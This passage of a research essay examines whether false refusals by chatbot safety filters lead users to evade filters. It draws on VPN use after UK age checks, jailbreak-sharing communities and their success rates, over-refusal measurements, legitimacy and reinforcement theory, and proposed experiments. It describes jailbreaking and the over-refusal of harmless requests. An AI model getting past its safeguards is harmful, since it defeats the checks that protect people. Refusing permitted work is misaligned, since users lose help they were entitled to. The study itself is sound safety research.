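The same reasoning applies to false refusals if v is the total trouble they cause. In the earlier example, a regular user lost less than an hour a year, which wouldn't justify spending three hours learning a workaround. For a specialist losing an hour and a half a month, the same workaround would save that much time in two months.

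A VPN opens every blocked site at once, but few chatbot workarounds are that general. A truthful explanation that gets one chemistry question answered doesn't help with a cybersecurity question, and a jailbreak that defeats one classifier may fail against the next. Substitutes also matter a great deal. Most people whom Fable refuses can ask another chatbot, whereas Instagram's users in China wanted the app that already had their friends and photographs.

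The Instagram block, like the block on eating-disorder tags, was deliberate. Still, most Instagram users were sharing ordinary photographs, so to them the block, like a false refusal, stopped something harmless. Fable's launch, which cut off nearly all of biology at once, was similar in some ways.

Hobbs and Roberts cite a Dutch drug policy that illustrates a remedy. Policymakers allowed coffee shops to sell cannabis because they worried that buyers would otherwise go to dealers who also sold harder drugs. The equivalent for a filter would be to let harmless questions through, so that ordinary users have no reason to look for general-purpose workarounds.

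Circumvention can also rise without any new block. Chang, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) found in *COVID-19 Increased Censorship Circumvention and Access to Sensitive Topics in China* that the pandemic led more people to bypass censorship as they looked for news about the crisis, which also exposed them to unrelated political material. Anyone who sees evasion increase after a filter becomes stricter therefore has to check whether demand for the blocked information also rose.

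### VPNs after the UK's age checks

A more recent surge in VPN use followed the UK's Online Safety Act, which from 25 July 2025 required services to use effective age checks to keep children away from pornography and other harmful material. According to The Independent, daily VPN users rose from about 650,000 before that date to more than 1.4 million in mid-August. By November the number had fallen to about 900,000, reversing roughly two thirds of the increase.

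The communications regulator Ofcom based the numbers on data from the analytics firm Apptopia, as Ofcom's *Monitoring of VPN usage under the Online Safety Act* explains. A count of daily users can't distinguish children evading a ban from adults avoiding a request for identification.

A child who gets past an age check is evading a block that the law intended. An adult who uses a VPN is allowed to see the material, but misleads the filter to avoid the inconvenience of proving their age. These adults are more like chatbot users who meet false refusals, although an age check isn't a false positive, because it is supposed to stop everyone until they have shown their age.

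Far more people seem to have complied or gone elsewhere. Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) counted over 69 million completed age checks on 32 services between July and December 2025, though one person can complete several. Estimated daily visitors to about 21,000 adult sites fell by around a third, but some of the missing visitors were probably still using the sites through VPNs, which the data only partly captured. Some sites without age checks became more popular, and almost half of the pornography services that children visited had no age checks.

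The fullest evidence about children is in BMG Research's *Children’s circumvention behaviours online* (2026), a survey of 2,299 people aged 11 to 17 that the UK government commissioned. In May 2026, 53% of them said they had chosen a site, app or game because it had no age check or an easy one, and 39% had got past a check at least once. The most common method was giving a false date of birth. Of all the children surveyed, 24% had got past a check by pretending to be someone else, and only 10% by changing their apparent location, as a VPN does.

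This looks very different from Ofcom's statement that circumvention "appears low". But BMG Research counted every kind of age check a child had ever got past, including tick boxes, whereas Ofcom was assessing the stricter checks that the act requires. Ofcom also warned that people may not admit to evasion.

The survey gives little sign that the new law drove a surge of children to VPNs. About 29% of the children who had used one said they had started 7 to 12 months earlier, a period that includes July 2025. That averages just under 5% a month. Another 7% had started in the month before the survey, long after the law took effect. Children don't remember dates precisely, so these figures could hide a brief spike, but they look more like steady growth.

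Children learned how to get past checks mainly from one another. Of those who had done it, 59% said they had learned from friends or others their own age, according to the main text of the survey report, though the figure in its summary is 50%. About a fifth had worked it out for themselves, and 18% had learned from online videos. Children who wanted adult content relied more on videos, forums and older friends, and only 14% of them had worked it out alone.

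For every child who discovered a method, two or three others had learned one from friends. If this holds for other kinds of filter, a study that looks only for people who taught themselves evasion after being blocked will miss most of the people who know how to evade them.

The survey also contains slight evidence of a gateway effect. The last time children used location tools to get past a check, they were as likely to want online games as adult content (35% each). Half of the children who had got past a check then saw something harmful. The share was 67% among current VPN users and 43% among those who had never used one, as we would expect if a VPN acquired for games exposed children to worse things. But children who want adult content also have more reason to get a VPN, and we can't tell from a single survey which came first.

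VPNs also have many innocent uses. The most common reason children gave for having one was to keep their activity private (30%), while 22% mentioned reaching age-restricted sites, apps or games. According to *The UK drops its VPN restrictions plan* (Stan, 2026), the UK government dropped a plan to restrict VPNs in July 2026 because its own research had found that children used them for privacy. A developer who treats every privacy tool or unusual phrasing as evidence of evasion would mistake innocent users for evaders.

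### Communities that shared jailbreaks

Groups of chatbot users have also exchanged workarounds. For *“Do Anything Now”* (2024), Shen, Chen and colleagues collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared on Reddit, Discord, websites and public datasets between December 2022 and December 2023. They identified 1,405 as jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to produce what its safeguards are meant to block. Many were variations on each other, and the researchers sorted them by similarity into 131 groups.

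A small number of enthusiasts did much of the sustained work on jailbreaks. Shen and colleagues found 28 accounts that had kept improving their prompts for more than 100 days. The five most effective prompts succeeded about 95% of the time against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of them had been online for over 240 days. Those models are long out of date, so the prompts are now only of historical interest. But they show that a public workaround can keep working for months, and anyone who finds it in that time can use it without practice.

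People outside these communities could also write their own jailbreaks. In *Don't Listen To Me* (2024), Yu, Liu and colleagues asked 92 people from varied backgrounds to try, and found that they often succeeded whether or not they knew much about language models. Because the participants were asked to do this, the study measured whether people can write jailbreaks, not whether they would try unprompted. Someone whose request for a recipe has just been refused may never think of trying one.

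The result counts against the idea that false refusals train people to evade filters. If beginners could already defeat the models of the time, practice on harmless requests would have added little to their ability. Skill should matter more now, because developers have added separate classifiers that make current filters harder to defeat. But rewording a question about predators is poor preparation for defeating a classifier that professional testers have spent weeks attacking. Practice is most likely to help against filters of moderate strength, which stop a first attempt but not a moderately experienced user.

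Sharing makes individual skill even less important. In WildChat, most jailbreaks appear in a user's opening prompt, as we would expect if people copy them ready-made. A person who copies a jailbreak needs to know where to look and be motivated enough to search, and false refusals can give people with harmless questions that motivation.

Cutting false positives would therefore affect the readers of these communities more than the writers. The people behind the 28 persistent accounts would probably have carried on even if no harmless requests had been refused, because defeating the model was their hobby. Suppose 10,000 people read a working jailbreak and 300 try it, 200 of them only because a filter keeps refusing their harmless questions. Removing those refusals would leave the jailbreak online and 100 people still using it, including any attackers.

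## Judging whether false refusals make a filter seem illegitimate

Anyone can copy a published jailbreak, so whether a person uses one may depend less on skill than on whether they feel they shouldn't bypass the filter. False refusals could weaken that feeling. The best-known theory of why people feel bound by rules comes from research on courts and police. Researchers have tested parts of it on social media, but hardly at all on chatbots.

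### Why people obey decisions they dislike

Tom Tyler, a psychologist at Yale Law School, argues that people obey authorities largely because they think those authorities are entitled to obedience. In *The Impact of Psychological Science on Policing*, Tyler et al. (2015) contrast this with decades of policy that relied mainly on sanctions and did not resolve public distrust. In Tyler's account, people accept unwelcome decisions more readily when they think the procedure was fair. For example, a driver may resent a fine less if the judge listened and checked the facts.

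*Procedural Justice and Self Governance on Twitter* (Katsaros, Tyler and colleagues, 2022) lists four criteria that people use to judge a procedure. Voice is the chance to explain one's situation. Neutrality means applying rules consistently and without bias, and explaining them. Respect is ordinary courtesy, and trust is the belief that the authority sincerely cares about people's needs.

A false refusal can damage all four. The user knows what they meant and can see that the filter got it wrong, so the decision looks careless. It also looks arbitrary if the same prompt gets through on a second try. Errors that affect one group can look like bias. An and colleagues mention that Google withdrew a portrait feature from its Gemini model after users complained that it refused harmless requests, such as one for a picture of white people smiling.

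Whether users respect a filter depends partly on the reason given for a refusal. Li and colleagues point out that a refusal on policy grounds attributes the limit to the company's rules, whereas one on ethical grounds presents the request itself as wrong. Users may be able to explain a request to the model, but not to a separate classifier. Users lose the most trust when they discover that a company has concealed something, as Anthropic did with a safeguard in Fable 5.

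A theory of courts and police may not apply to a company's software. Katsaros and colleagues point out that the state has a kind of legitimacy that private firms may lack. They also explain that fair treatment matters to people partly because it confirms their standing in a group they belong to. People care more about the outcome when they deal with outsiders. Most people use a chatbot alone and may feel little attachment to the company that makes it. If so, a courteous refusal will do less to make the filter seem legitimate than Tyler's work on policing suggests, and losing the answer will matter more.

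### Legitimacy, satisfaction and competence

People can be dissatisfied with a filter, or think it incompetent, and still respect it. Airline passengers grumble when metal detectors go off for belt buckles, but few try to sneak past. Conversely, a researcher might think that a filter identifies questions about AI development perfectly and that the company has no right to restrict them.

The cry-wolf effect makes users doubt only the filter's competence, whereas a loss of legitimacy means they no longer feel they should comply with refusals they think are mistaken. A more accurate classifier would help with the cry-wolf effect, but it wouldn't satisfy someone who objects to the company making the rule at all.

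### The dispute over cause and effect

Much of the evidence for Tyler's theory is correlational. In an exchange in volume 13 of the *Annual Review of Law and Social Science* (2017), Nagin and Telep agreed that people who think the police treat them fairly tend to see the police as legitimate, and that people who see the police as legitimate tend to obey the law. But they found that nobody had shown that changing how officers behave changes either these beliefs or compliance. Someone brought up to respect the law might think well of the police and commit few crimes however officers behave.

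Tyler agreed that research on policing was thin, but replied that large literatures in social psychology and management, including experiments, made the theory plausible enough to act on. Nagin and Telep welcomed the agreement about the shortage of evidence and said the main dispute was over how to describe it to policymakers. In *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, Nagin and Telep later reviewed newer studies and came to a similar conclusion about crime.

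Surveys of chatbot users would face the same difficulty. In addition, people who already use jailbreaks have a motive to call the filter illegitimate, because that makes the habit easier to defend. A survey could therefore find a strong link between evading the filter and calling it illegitimate, even if false refusals had caused neither.

How much proof a developer needs depends on the change. Tyler's standard seems good enough for making refusals more courteous, which has little downside and is worth doing anyway. Loosening a biology filter in the hope that grateful users will stop evading it is much riskier, so Nagin and Telep's standard is the right one for that change.

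### Rule-breaking after moderation on Twitter and Facebook

*Content Moderation Justice and Fairness on Social Media* (2024) assumes that users who see moderation as unfair are likely to stop following a platform's rules. Katsaros and colleagues tested this with Twitter's help. They surveyed users whom Twitter had recently required to delete a tweet for breaking its rules on hateful conduct, abuse or the promotion of self-harm. Of the 186,405 users invited, 10,487 started the survey. The researchers asked whether the process had been fair, then checked Twitter's records for new violations over the next 90 days.

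About 22% of the users broke a rule again, and those who had felt fairly treated were slightly less likely to do so. The standardised coefficient was −0.05 in the paper's text and −0.07 in its diagram. Given the 22% reoffending rate, a user whose fairness rating was one standard deviation higher was roughly two to three percentage points less likely to reoffend. Fairness and previous violations together explained only 3% of the variation in reoffending.

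Views of the procedure predicted users' sense of overall fairness better than agreement with the decision did (0.52 against 0.35). This suggests that a platform can make a mistake and still seem fair if it handles the case well. But the two measures probably overlap, because one of the seven procedural questions was whether users understood why Twitter wanted the tweet gone, and people who agree with a decision will more readily say they understand it.

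The study also didn't separate mistaken removals from correct ones. A third of the respondents said they had thought the tweet was appropriate, which could mean that Twitter was wrong or that they didn't know the rules. Katsaros and colleagues warn that their design can't establish causes. They cite an earlier study whose design could, in which users who received information about a platform's rules in the week after a removal had fewer posts removed later. But those users may have learned the rules and accidentally broken fewer of them, without thinking any better of the platform.

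The best causal evidence on automated moderation comes from *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022), which analyzed 412 million Facebook comments that adults in the United States posted over three months. A classifier scored comments for violence and incitement. Facebook hid comments that scored above one threshold. If a comment scored above a second, higher threshold, Facebook deleted it and warned the commenter.

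Comments just below the deletion threshold are much like comments just above it, so a sudden difference in what their authors do next is probably due to the deletion. Other systems sometimes override the classifier, and the estimate has to allow for this:

effect of deletion = jump in later behaviour at the threshold / jump in the chance of deletion at the threshold

For example, if crossing the threshold raised the chance of deletion by 50 percentage points and cut later violations by 0.06 per user, the effect of a deletion would be 0.12 fewer violations.

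For first-time offenders, deletion led to about 0.12 fewer hidden or deleted comments over the next week, a drop of about half from the average of 0.23 among users just below the threshold. Deletion also reduced commenting by about a third, or 4.6 comments from an average of 13. Over 28 days, the drop in violations remained, but the effect on commenting was no longer clear. Hiding a comment had no clear effect on either.

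This finding fits poorly with the idea that wrongful blocks provoke defiance. Comments that barely reach the deletion threshold have the lowest scores of those the classifier deletes, so they should include a relatively large share of mistakes. Yet Facebook detected fewer later violations by the people who wrote them.

However, Facebook could count only the violations it caught. An author who switched to coded spelling after a deletion, as some TikTok creators did, would appear in these data to have stopped breaking the rules. The warning may also have worked through fear of penalties, in which case the result is not evidence about legitimacy. Facebook users also lost very little by giving up a threatening remark, much less than a biologist who gives up a question and goes without the answer.

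### Reactance

A block can also provoke people before they have formed any view of the rule-maker. Psychologists call the urge to recover a freedom that feels threatened "reactance". In a 1976 experiment described in Macmillan's *Social Influence*, researchers put a polite sign against graffiti in one campus restroom and a much harsher one in another. Two weeks later, the restroom with the harsher sign had more graffiti. *Reactance and Norm Appeal in Anti-Littering Messages* (Reich and Robertson, 1979) likewise found that children at public swimming pools littered more after an explicit command than after an appeal to social norms.

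Giving a reason for a refusal may not help much. Sittenthaler, Steindl and Jonas (2015), in *Legitimate vs. illegitimate restrictions*, asked 57 students in Salzburg to imagine phoning about a flat. In one version the landlord rejected them for being students and hung up. In another the landlord apologised and explained that earlier student tenants had caused trouble. A control group imagined getting the flat. Average reactance on a five-point scale was 3.84 without the explanation, 3.78 with it and 2.19 in the control group. Heart rates rose at once in students who got no explanation, but only after a delay in those who got one.

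With about 19 students in each group, the experiment could have missed a difference of 0.4 points between the two rejections, but a difference that size would still have left most of the reactance in place. It is debatable whether the "legitimate" rejection was legitimate, though, since many students would think it unfair to be rejected for what other tenants did. A stronger reason might have calmed them more.

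If justified and unjustified blocks provoke similar reactance, false refusals stand out only because they are so much more common.

Being well liked may also do little to protect a developer from reactance. Worchel, Arnold and Baker (1975), in *The Effects of Censorship on Attitude Change*, told students that a campus group had stopped them from hearing a recorded speech. The researchers varied whether students liked the group, whether it had studied the topic, and whether students agreed with the speech. In seven of the eight combinations, censorship made students want to hear the speech more. The exception was when a well-liked group that had studied the topic censored a speech the students disagreed with. Chatbot users rarely fit that exception, because they choose their own questions.

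The closest recent experiment used a chatbot that corrected people without refusing anything. In *Polite But Boring?* (Cox, Wester and van Berkel, 2026), 158 people told a chatbot about a plan, such as eating fast food against medical advice, and it told them to do something else. On seven-point scales, blunt corrections scored 2.45 for anger and 2.75 for threat to freedom, compared with 1.73 and 2.00 for polite ones. The differences are clear, but even the blunt chatbot provoked little anger on average.

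None of these studies tracked whether irritation became a lasting habit. Bessarabova, in *The Dynamics of Reactance and Cognitive Structure*, found signs that reactance may not persist. Reactance could therefore explain an angry retry within a minute better than it explains evasion a month later, which would require a more lasting change in how someone sees the filter.

### Whether it is wrong to work around a mistaken block

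A user who feels no duty to respect a mistaken block might be right. A rule against helping people make biological weapons doesn't cover a novelist's question about predators, so a novelist who gets an answer hasn't defeated its purpose. Repairing the misunderstanding raises no moral problem, because the user tells the truth. It is harder to judge a user who invents a profession to get an answer they should have had anyway.

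*Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) starts from the view that a rule may not deserve compliance if its maker had no right to impose it, its content is indefensible, someone applies it unfairly, or the case deserves an exception. Its examples of unfair application include opacity and denial of appeal, which are familiar complaints about filters.

The researchers had Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, generate 1,290 requests for help in breaking rules, including control requests about rules that deserve to be followed, and sent them to 18 language model configurations. The models refused 75.4% of the requests to evade indefensible rules, and still refused 59.6% when the researchers excluded cases where a helpful answer might require dangerous knowledge. In more than half of the refusals, the model discussed whether the rule deserved to be followed and declined anyway.

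This supports the idea that refusing to help someone break a rule can itself be a moral mistake, but it gives much weaker support for evading a mistaken filter. Pattison and colleagues kept only cases in which a reasonable person would see the injustice immediately. This mainly removed cases of unfair application, where platform policies or automated enforcement were frustrating but debatably unjust. False refusals will often be cases of this kind. The researchers also required that the user ask for help breaking the rule rather than challenging it, so the study provides little evidence about users who could have complained instead.

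The opposing argument is that users can't be trusted to judge their own exceptions. They benefit from deciding in their own favor and may not know why a harmless-looking detail is dangerous. A filter also can't distinguish a sincere exception from a false one. Suppose that, in the earlier example, the people behind all 5,000 wrongly blocked requests and 20 of the 95 dangerous ones feel sure that their requests are harmless. They are right 99.6% of the time, but if they all disguise their requests successfully, 20 dangerous requests get through.

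A person can have excellent grounds for thinking a block is mistaken, but it would be disastrous if everyone bypassed the blocks they thought were mistaken. Grok-4, the most permissive model in *Blind Refusal*, helped with 58.0% of requests to evade indefensible rules, but also with 33.5% of requests to evade rules that deserved compliance. People who get used to overriding filters might be no better than Grok-4 at distinguishing between the two kinds of rules.

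The force of this argument depends on the stakes and the alternatives. Twenty mistakes are intolerable if each could help someone start an epidemic, but trivial if the filter blocks swear words. Insisting on compliance is also easier when users can appeal quickly or ask another chatbot than when their employer allows only one product and nobody answers complaints. Lying privately to a low-stakes filter about a harmless question is a small wrong, if it is one at all. Publishing a general workaround is much harder to defend, because the person who posts it doesn't know who will use it.

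If a developer blocks elementary biology on purpose, as a safety margin, the filter is working as intended, and a user who objects has to argue that the rule is too broad. It may be, but knowing that requires judging risks the user usually can't see. The refusal also rarely makes clear whether the block was a mistake or a precaution.

### Measuring respect for a filter

Most studies of chatbot refusals, including those by Pasch and by Wester and colleagues, measure satisfaction, which doesn't show whether someone who dislikes a refusal still feels bound by it.

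*Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) came closer by asking people what models ought to do. How the model responded explained about 22% of the variation in these ethical judgements, while whether the user's motive was benign or malicious explained only 0.04%. People therefore seemed to judge a refusal almost entirely by its form, not by whether the user deserved it. This counts against the idea that false refusals do special damage to legitimacy, although people may care more about a wrongful refusal when it happens to them. The study measured satisfaction, frustration and willingness to use the model again, but not whether people felt a duty to comply.

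A survey that asked about the duty directly could use statements like these, with answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

| What it measures | Statement |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | This filter often blocks harmless requests. |
| Satisfaction | I am happy with how the chatbot handled my request. |
| Voice | I had a fair chance to explain what I wanted. |
| Respect | The refusal was respectful towards me. |
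| Reactance | The refusal threatened my freedom to choose. |
| Right to make the rule | The company is entitled to decide which requests its chatbot answers. |
| Duty after a mistake | If the filter blocks a harmless request, I should not disguise it to get an answer. |
| Duty after a correct block | If the filter blocks a dangerous request, I should not disguise it to get an answer. |
| Fear of penalties | I would not disguise a request, because I might lose my account. |

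The researchers would first have to explain that lying about a request's purpose counts as disguising it, but truthfully clarifying the request does not. Otherwise many people would report evasion when they had only clarified a request. Some respondents will also give the answer that sounds respectable, so the survey should be anonymous and, ideally, linked with respondents' consent to their later behaviour.

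Suppose 60 of 100 refused users agree that the filter is often wrong, but only 15 of those 60 reject any duty to respect it. A single question about "trust in the filter" would probably group all 60 together. A developer who treated all 60 as likely evaders would overestimate the number of evaders fourfold, because the other 45 criticize the filter but still comply with it.

The two statements about duty matter most for carry-over. If false refusals weaken only users' sense of duty to respect mistaken blocks, users still accept the rule but make exceptions for themselves, much like employees who practise shadow security. It would be more serious if users felt less duty to respect correct blocks, because mistakes about harmless requests would then have weakened the filter's authority over dangerous ones.

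## Testing whether false refusals cause later evasion

A survey can show whether people still feel bound by a filter, but some people may get into the habit of evading it without changing their minds. The habit could form simply because retrying works. A user gets a false refusal, sends the request again in another form and receives the answer. The answer rewards the retry, and people tend to repeat what has just been rewarded.

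### Why an unreliable trick can become a stubborn habit

Retries often fail, and research on learning suggests that these failures could make the habit last longer. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* explains that rewarding a behaviour every time teaches it quickly, but the behaviour soon dies out once the rewards stop. If the rewards were unpredictable, the behaviour lasts much longer without them. Psychologists call this the partial reinforcement extinction effect.

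*Affective–associative two-process theory* describes how researchers test for the effect in two phases. In the first, one group of subjects earns a reward every time they respond to a cue, and another group earns it only sometimes. In the second, the rewards stop or shrink, and the researchers measure how long each group keeps responding.

One explanation is that subjects have to miss several expected rewards before they can tell that anything has changed. If a user's retries have always worked, a single failure is a clear sign of a change. If they have worked half the time, four failures in a row would still happen by chance about 6% of the time, so a fifth attempt is reasonable.

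Other theories emphasise what subjects learn from the failures. They may get used to responding while expecting disappointment, or learn that rewards tend to follow a run of failures. A user who usually gets through on the third attempt might similarly learn to treat two refusals as a normal part of asking.

These experiments are only indirect evidence about chatbot users. *Reinforcement Contingency Learning in Children with ADHD* notes that researchers have tested the effect mainly in animals. Gambling is the obvious human parallel, since slot machines pay out rarely and people keep playing through long runs of losses. Even for gambling, *Why are Some Games More Addictive than Others* describes the evidence on partial reinforcement as sparse.

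The effect also predicts persistence only in the behavior that was rewarded. For many users, that behavior will be resending the same text or truthfully explaining the request, neither of which is evasion. People also know what they are asking for, so someone who has learned to persist when a homework question is refused may still stop when a dangerous request is refused.

### How often a second attempt works

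If each retry has an independent 50% chance of success, at least one of three retries will succeed 87.5% of the time (1 − 0.5³). With most current models, retrying unchanged text succeeds far less than 50% of the time.

In August 2026 Jordan took prompts that six models had refused, left out the plainly harmful ones, and ran each remaining prompt four more times on the model that had refused it. Of the 4,518 combinations of model and prompt, only about 400 (9%) produced both refusals and answers in the new runs. If every run had been a coin toss, about seven in eight would have. The 9% leaves out prompts that a model answered on all four new runs, so it is not a success rate for retries.

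*DeflectBench* (2026), which tests whether models will write fallacious arguments, gives a better idea of how often resending a refused prompt works. It ran 1,200 combinations of claim and prompt five times each. GPT-5.5 refused every time for 48.4% of the combinations and never refused for 44.1%. The counts for the rest imply that someone who resubmitted the same text after a refusal would have got an answer only about 3% of the time.

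Smaller models are less consistent. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four small open models on 876 harmful prompts. With the randomness of the models' answers set high, between 12.6% and 23.6% of the prompts got different treatment at least once in five runs, though some of these changes were only from a refusal to a partial answer. Requests for copyrighted text were the least stable, while prompts with words like "bomb" were more stable than average. This suggests that chance matters most for borderline requests, where many false refusals also occur.

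Some of the luck comes from the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) sampled several pieces of reasoning for each prompt, then several answers from each piece. Refusals varied much less among answers from the same piece of reasoning.

Rewording a prompt can affect whether a model refuses it far more than chance does. *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets* (2026) used several wordings to ask a model to recommend doctors, nursing homes and other local services. The model never refused requests for a list, but for doctors and nursing homes it refused 64% to 84% of requests about advice or trust. Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, found similar contradictions among about 10,000 paraphrased prompts. They removed the randomness from the models' answers,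 so the wording alone made the difference, although some of their paraphrases matched only loosely in meaning.

A 50% success rate is therefore plausible for a well-chosen rewording of a harmless request. Even then, the 87.5% figure may be too high because it assumes that every request has the same chance. If half of all refused requests always get through on the first retry and the other half never get through, the average is still 50%, but three retries succeed no more often than one.

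### How many rewarded retries a filter produces

A rough estimate of how much practice a filter gives its users is:

rewarded retries = requests × false positive rate × share retried × share successful

Suppose a user sends 300 harmless requests a month, retries 60% of the false refusals once, and succeeds on half of those retries. A false positive rate of 0.5% gives 0.45 successful retries a month, or about one every ten weeks. A rate of 5% gives 4.5 a month, or about one a week.

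The 60% figure is invented and probably too high. In the public logs Kireyev analysed, only about 11% of refused conversations continued with a rewording, a jailbreak tactic or an empty message. Some of the other users will have retried in a new conversation, so the true share is probably between 11% and 60%.

| False positive rate | Share retried | Share successful | Rewarded retries a month |
|---|---|---|---|
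| 0.5% | 60% | 50% | 0.45 |
| 5% | 60% | 50% | 4.5 |
| 0.5% | 11% | 50% | 0.08 |
| 5% | 11% | 50% | 0.83 |
| 5% | 60% | 3% | 0.27 |

With the lower retry share, a user of the 0.5% filter gets one rewarded retry a year, which seems too few to build a habit. With the original assumptions, a specialist who has a tenth of their requests wrongly flagged would get nine a month. Nobody has measured how many rewarded retries it takes to form a habit, so the model is more useful for comparing filters and users than for predicting how many people will become evaders.

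The estimate of 4.5 rewarded retries a month also includes honest repairs. If one retry in five involved a disguise (this share is also invented), the user would succeed with a disguise about once a month.

### Why a correlation would mislead

A developer that searched its logs would probably find a link between false refusals and later evasion even if the refusals had no effect. People whose requests fall near a filter's boundary get more false refusals, and they also differ from other users in their jobs, curiosity and interest in testing limits.

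Suppose 100 of a service's 1,000 users enjoy testing filters. Each gets ten false refusals a year, and 30 of them disguise a forbidden request at some point. The other 900 get one false refusal each, and nine of them disguise a forbidden request. Users with ten false refusals are then 30 times as likely to evade the filter as users with one, even if no refusal changed anyone's behaviour.

Comparing users who were refused with users who got an answer can greatly overstate the effect of a refusal. Kireyev found that among users of Koala-13b, an early open model, those who were refused were 21 percentage points less likely to write again. After Kireyev adjusted for the content and riskiness of the prompts, the gap shrank to 3 points and was no longer distinguishable from zero. Most of the original gap arose because people who send risky prompts tend to leave sooner whatever the model does.

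Adjusting for a risk score alone isn't enough, because very different requests can have the same score. In one set of conversations, matching by score paired a request for code to "destroy world" with an exam question about a facial nerve. Logs also lack many of the factors that would need adjusting for, such as whether the user enjoys a challenge.

### Transfer and the closest study

The kind of carry-over that matters most here is transfer, the use of a learned tactic on a request that a filter rightly blocks.

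Persistence may transfer more easily than any particular tactic. *Frustrative nonreward*, a review of how animals react when an expected reward doesn't come, describes an experiment on rats from a strain bred for poor avoidance learning. Rats given extensive training with occasional rewards drank less alcohol than those trained with constant rewards. According to the review, this suggests that animals can develop a general resistance to frustration. A chatbot user might likewise become more patient with refusals of every kind without learning how to disguise requests.

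No known study has followed people from a false refusal to a later request that a filter rightly blocked. Kireyev's study comes closest because chance determined which users were refused. For example, one request for an invented cartoon episode appeared word for word in ten conversations with a version of GPT-4 Turbo, which refused it nine times and answered it once. But all the prompts were at least slightly risky, and Kireyev did not follow users beyond their next message to see whether they later tried to evade a justified block.

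Someone could extend this method by checking whether users who had an unlucky refusal were more likely to try a jailbreak a month later. However, the method assumes that one conversation doesn't affect another, which is what the new study would have to test. In the three largest sets of conversations, 77% to 84% of the matched pairs also came from the same internet address, so there were few separate groups of lucky and unlucky users to compare.

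The method also requires refusals to be unpredictable. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of the risky prompts it received, and its refusals were so predictable that Kireyev could not estimate the effect precisely. A classifier that always gives the same text the same score would leave no chance variation in refusals to study.

### Varying the threshold at random

The most convincing test would be an experiment in which a developer randomly assigns users to a stricter or looser filter on topics where a mistake does no harm, such as school biology, and keeps every other filter the same. After a few months, the developer would put both groups on the same filter and count how many people in each disguised a request that the filter was right to block. Both groups need the same filter at this stage because people with a stricter one have more blocks to evade, so they could evade more often without having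 learned anything.

The comparison should include everyone in each group, even people who were never refused. Comparing only those who were refused would bring back the differences between groups that random assignment had removed.

Kireyev points out that experiments on refusals usually require a developer to answer risky prompts that it would otherwise refuse, and that businesses using another company's model can't change its refusals. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues warn that malicious users could exploit such an experiment on a social network. Varying refusals only on harmless topics avoids most of the danger. If the developer keeps its current filter for half the users and loosens it for the other half, the experiment also causes no extra false refusals.

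If people switch to another chatbot, as one of Tang and colleagues' interviewees did, the developer will count them as users who never evade, whatever they do elsewhere. The developer would need to report how many people left each group and survey some of those who left. Users can also share workarounds with the other group, which would make the effect look smaller than it is. Assigning whole workplaces to the same filter would reduce this sharing.

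A developer that won't run an experiment can compare users whose harmless requests scored just above and just below the threshold. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues used this approach to study Facebook's deletions, and it works well for a classifier with fixed scores. They found that deleting a repeat offender's comment led to about 0.28 fewer detected violations over the next 28 days, compared with 0.19 fewer for a first offender. The estimates are too imprecise to show that the effects differ, but there is no sign that a second deletion provoked people. However, repeat offenders also got a one-day suspension, and Facebook couldn't count evasion it failed to detect.

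### Comparing users before and after a filter change

Filter changes offer another test, and Anthropic has both loosened and tightened its filters. In August 2026 it cut Fable 5's biology fallbacks by about 85%. When it redeployed the model, it used a new classifier that flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often. If false refusals teach evasion, programmers should have become more likely to disguise rightly blocked requests after the redeployment, compared with users whose topics were filtered as before.

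The calculation subtracts one change from another:

effect = (affected users after − before) − (other users after − before)

Suppose the share of programmers who disguise a rightly blocked request rises from 2.0% to 2.6%, while the share of other users who do so rises from 2.0% to 2.3%. The estimated effect is the difference between the two increases, 0.3 percentage points. The other 0.3 points of the programmers' increase could have come from a new jailbreak available to everyone.

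Without this comparison group, a study might attribute to the filter a change that would have happened anyway. *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (Srinivasan, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues, 2019) faced a similar problem in studying comments that moderators removed from ChangeMyView, a debating forum on Reddit. People may behave differently after a removal because of the removal itself, or because they were already in a heated argument. Likewise, a chatbot user who has just received a false refusal may be exploring a sensitive subject, and may already have been about to ask riskier questions.

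Srinivasan and colleagues separated the two causes by studying people who kept commenting in the hours before a moderator removed one of their comments. Removal reduced rule-breaking soon afterwards, but they found no evidence that it improved behaviour in other ways. This approach won't work for chatbot filters, which block requests immediately. The study also assumed that moderators never removed an acceptable comment, so it didn't measure the effects of mistaken removals.

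The August update is a weaker test than the redeployment because habits formed under partial reinforcement should persist after the rewards stop. If biology users kept evading filters in September, the old filter might have trained them well or had no effect on them. A more informative test would compare people who began asking about biology in July with people who began in September and never encountered the old filter. The two groups might still differ, since news of the update could have attracted more professional biologists.

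### A laboratory test with a later task

In a laboratory, researchers can separate the effects of practice from those of resentment. In the first session, they would randomly assign each participant one of four filters and have them use a chatbot for harmless tasks.

| Group | First session | Reason for including it |
|---|---|---|
| A | No false refusals | Shows how often people evade anyway |
| B | False refusals, and no retry works | Adds resentment without rewarded practice |
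| C | False refusals, and half of retries work | Adds occasional rewards |
| D | False refusals, and every retry works | Adds constant rewards |

A week later, the same people would use a different chatbot with a clear rule against revealing, say, a fictional patient's records. They would earn a small bonus for completing a task that the records would make easier, but they could also skip the task or ask for a review. The researchers would count how many people lied or disguised a request to get the records.

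If group B evaded more than group A, resentment or a loss of legitimacy would be enough to cause evasion. If group C evaded more than group B, rewarded practice would matter too. Partial reinforcement also predicts that people in group C would keep trying through more refusals than people in group D.

The researchers would assign each participant a role and a purpose. Unlike researchers who read chat logs, they would then know which of the participants' explanations were true.

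The experiment's main weakness is that the records are fictional, so a leak would harm nobody. Participants may treat the second filter as a puzzle, especially with a bonus on offer, and evade it more readily than they would a real one. This would raise evasion rates in all four groups, so the differences between groups would be more reliable than the rates themselves. The experiment could show that transfer happens, but not how common it is among ordinary users.

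### How many people a test needs

Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-Squared Over D-Squared*, offered a simple rule for the number of people needed in each of two groups:

n = 16p(1 − p) / d²

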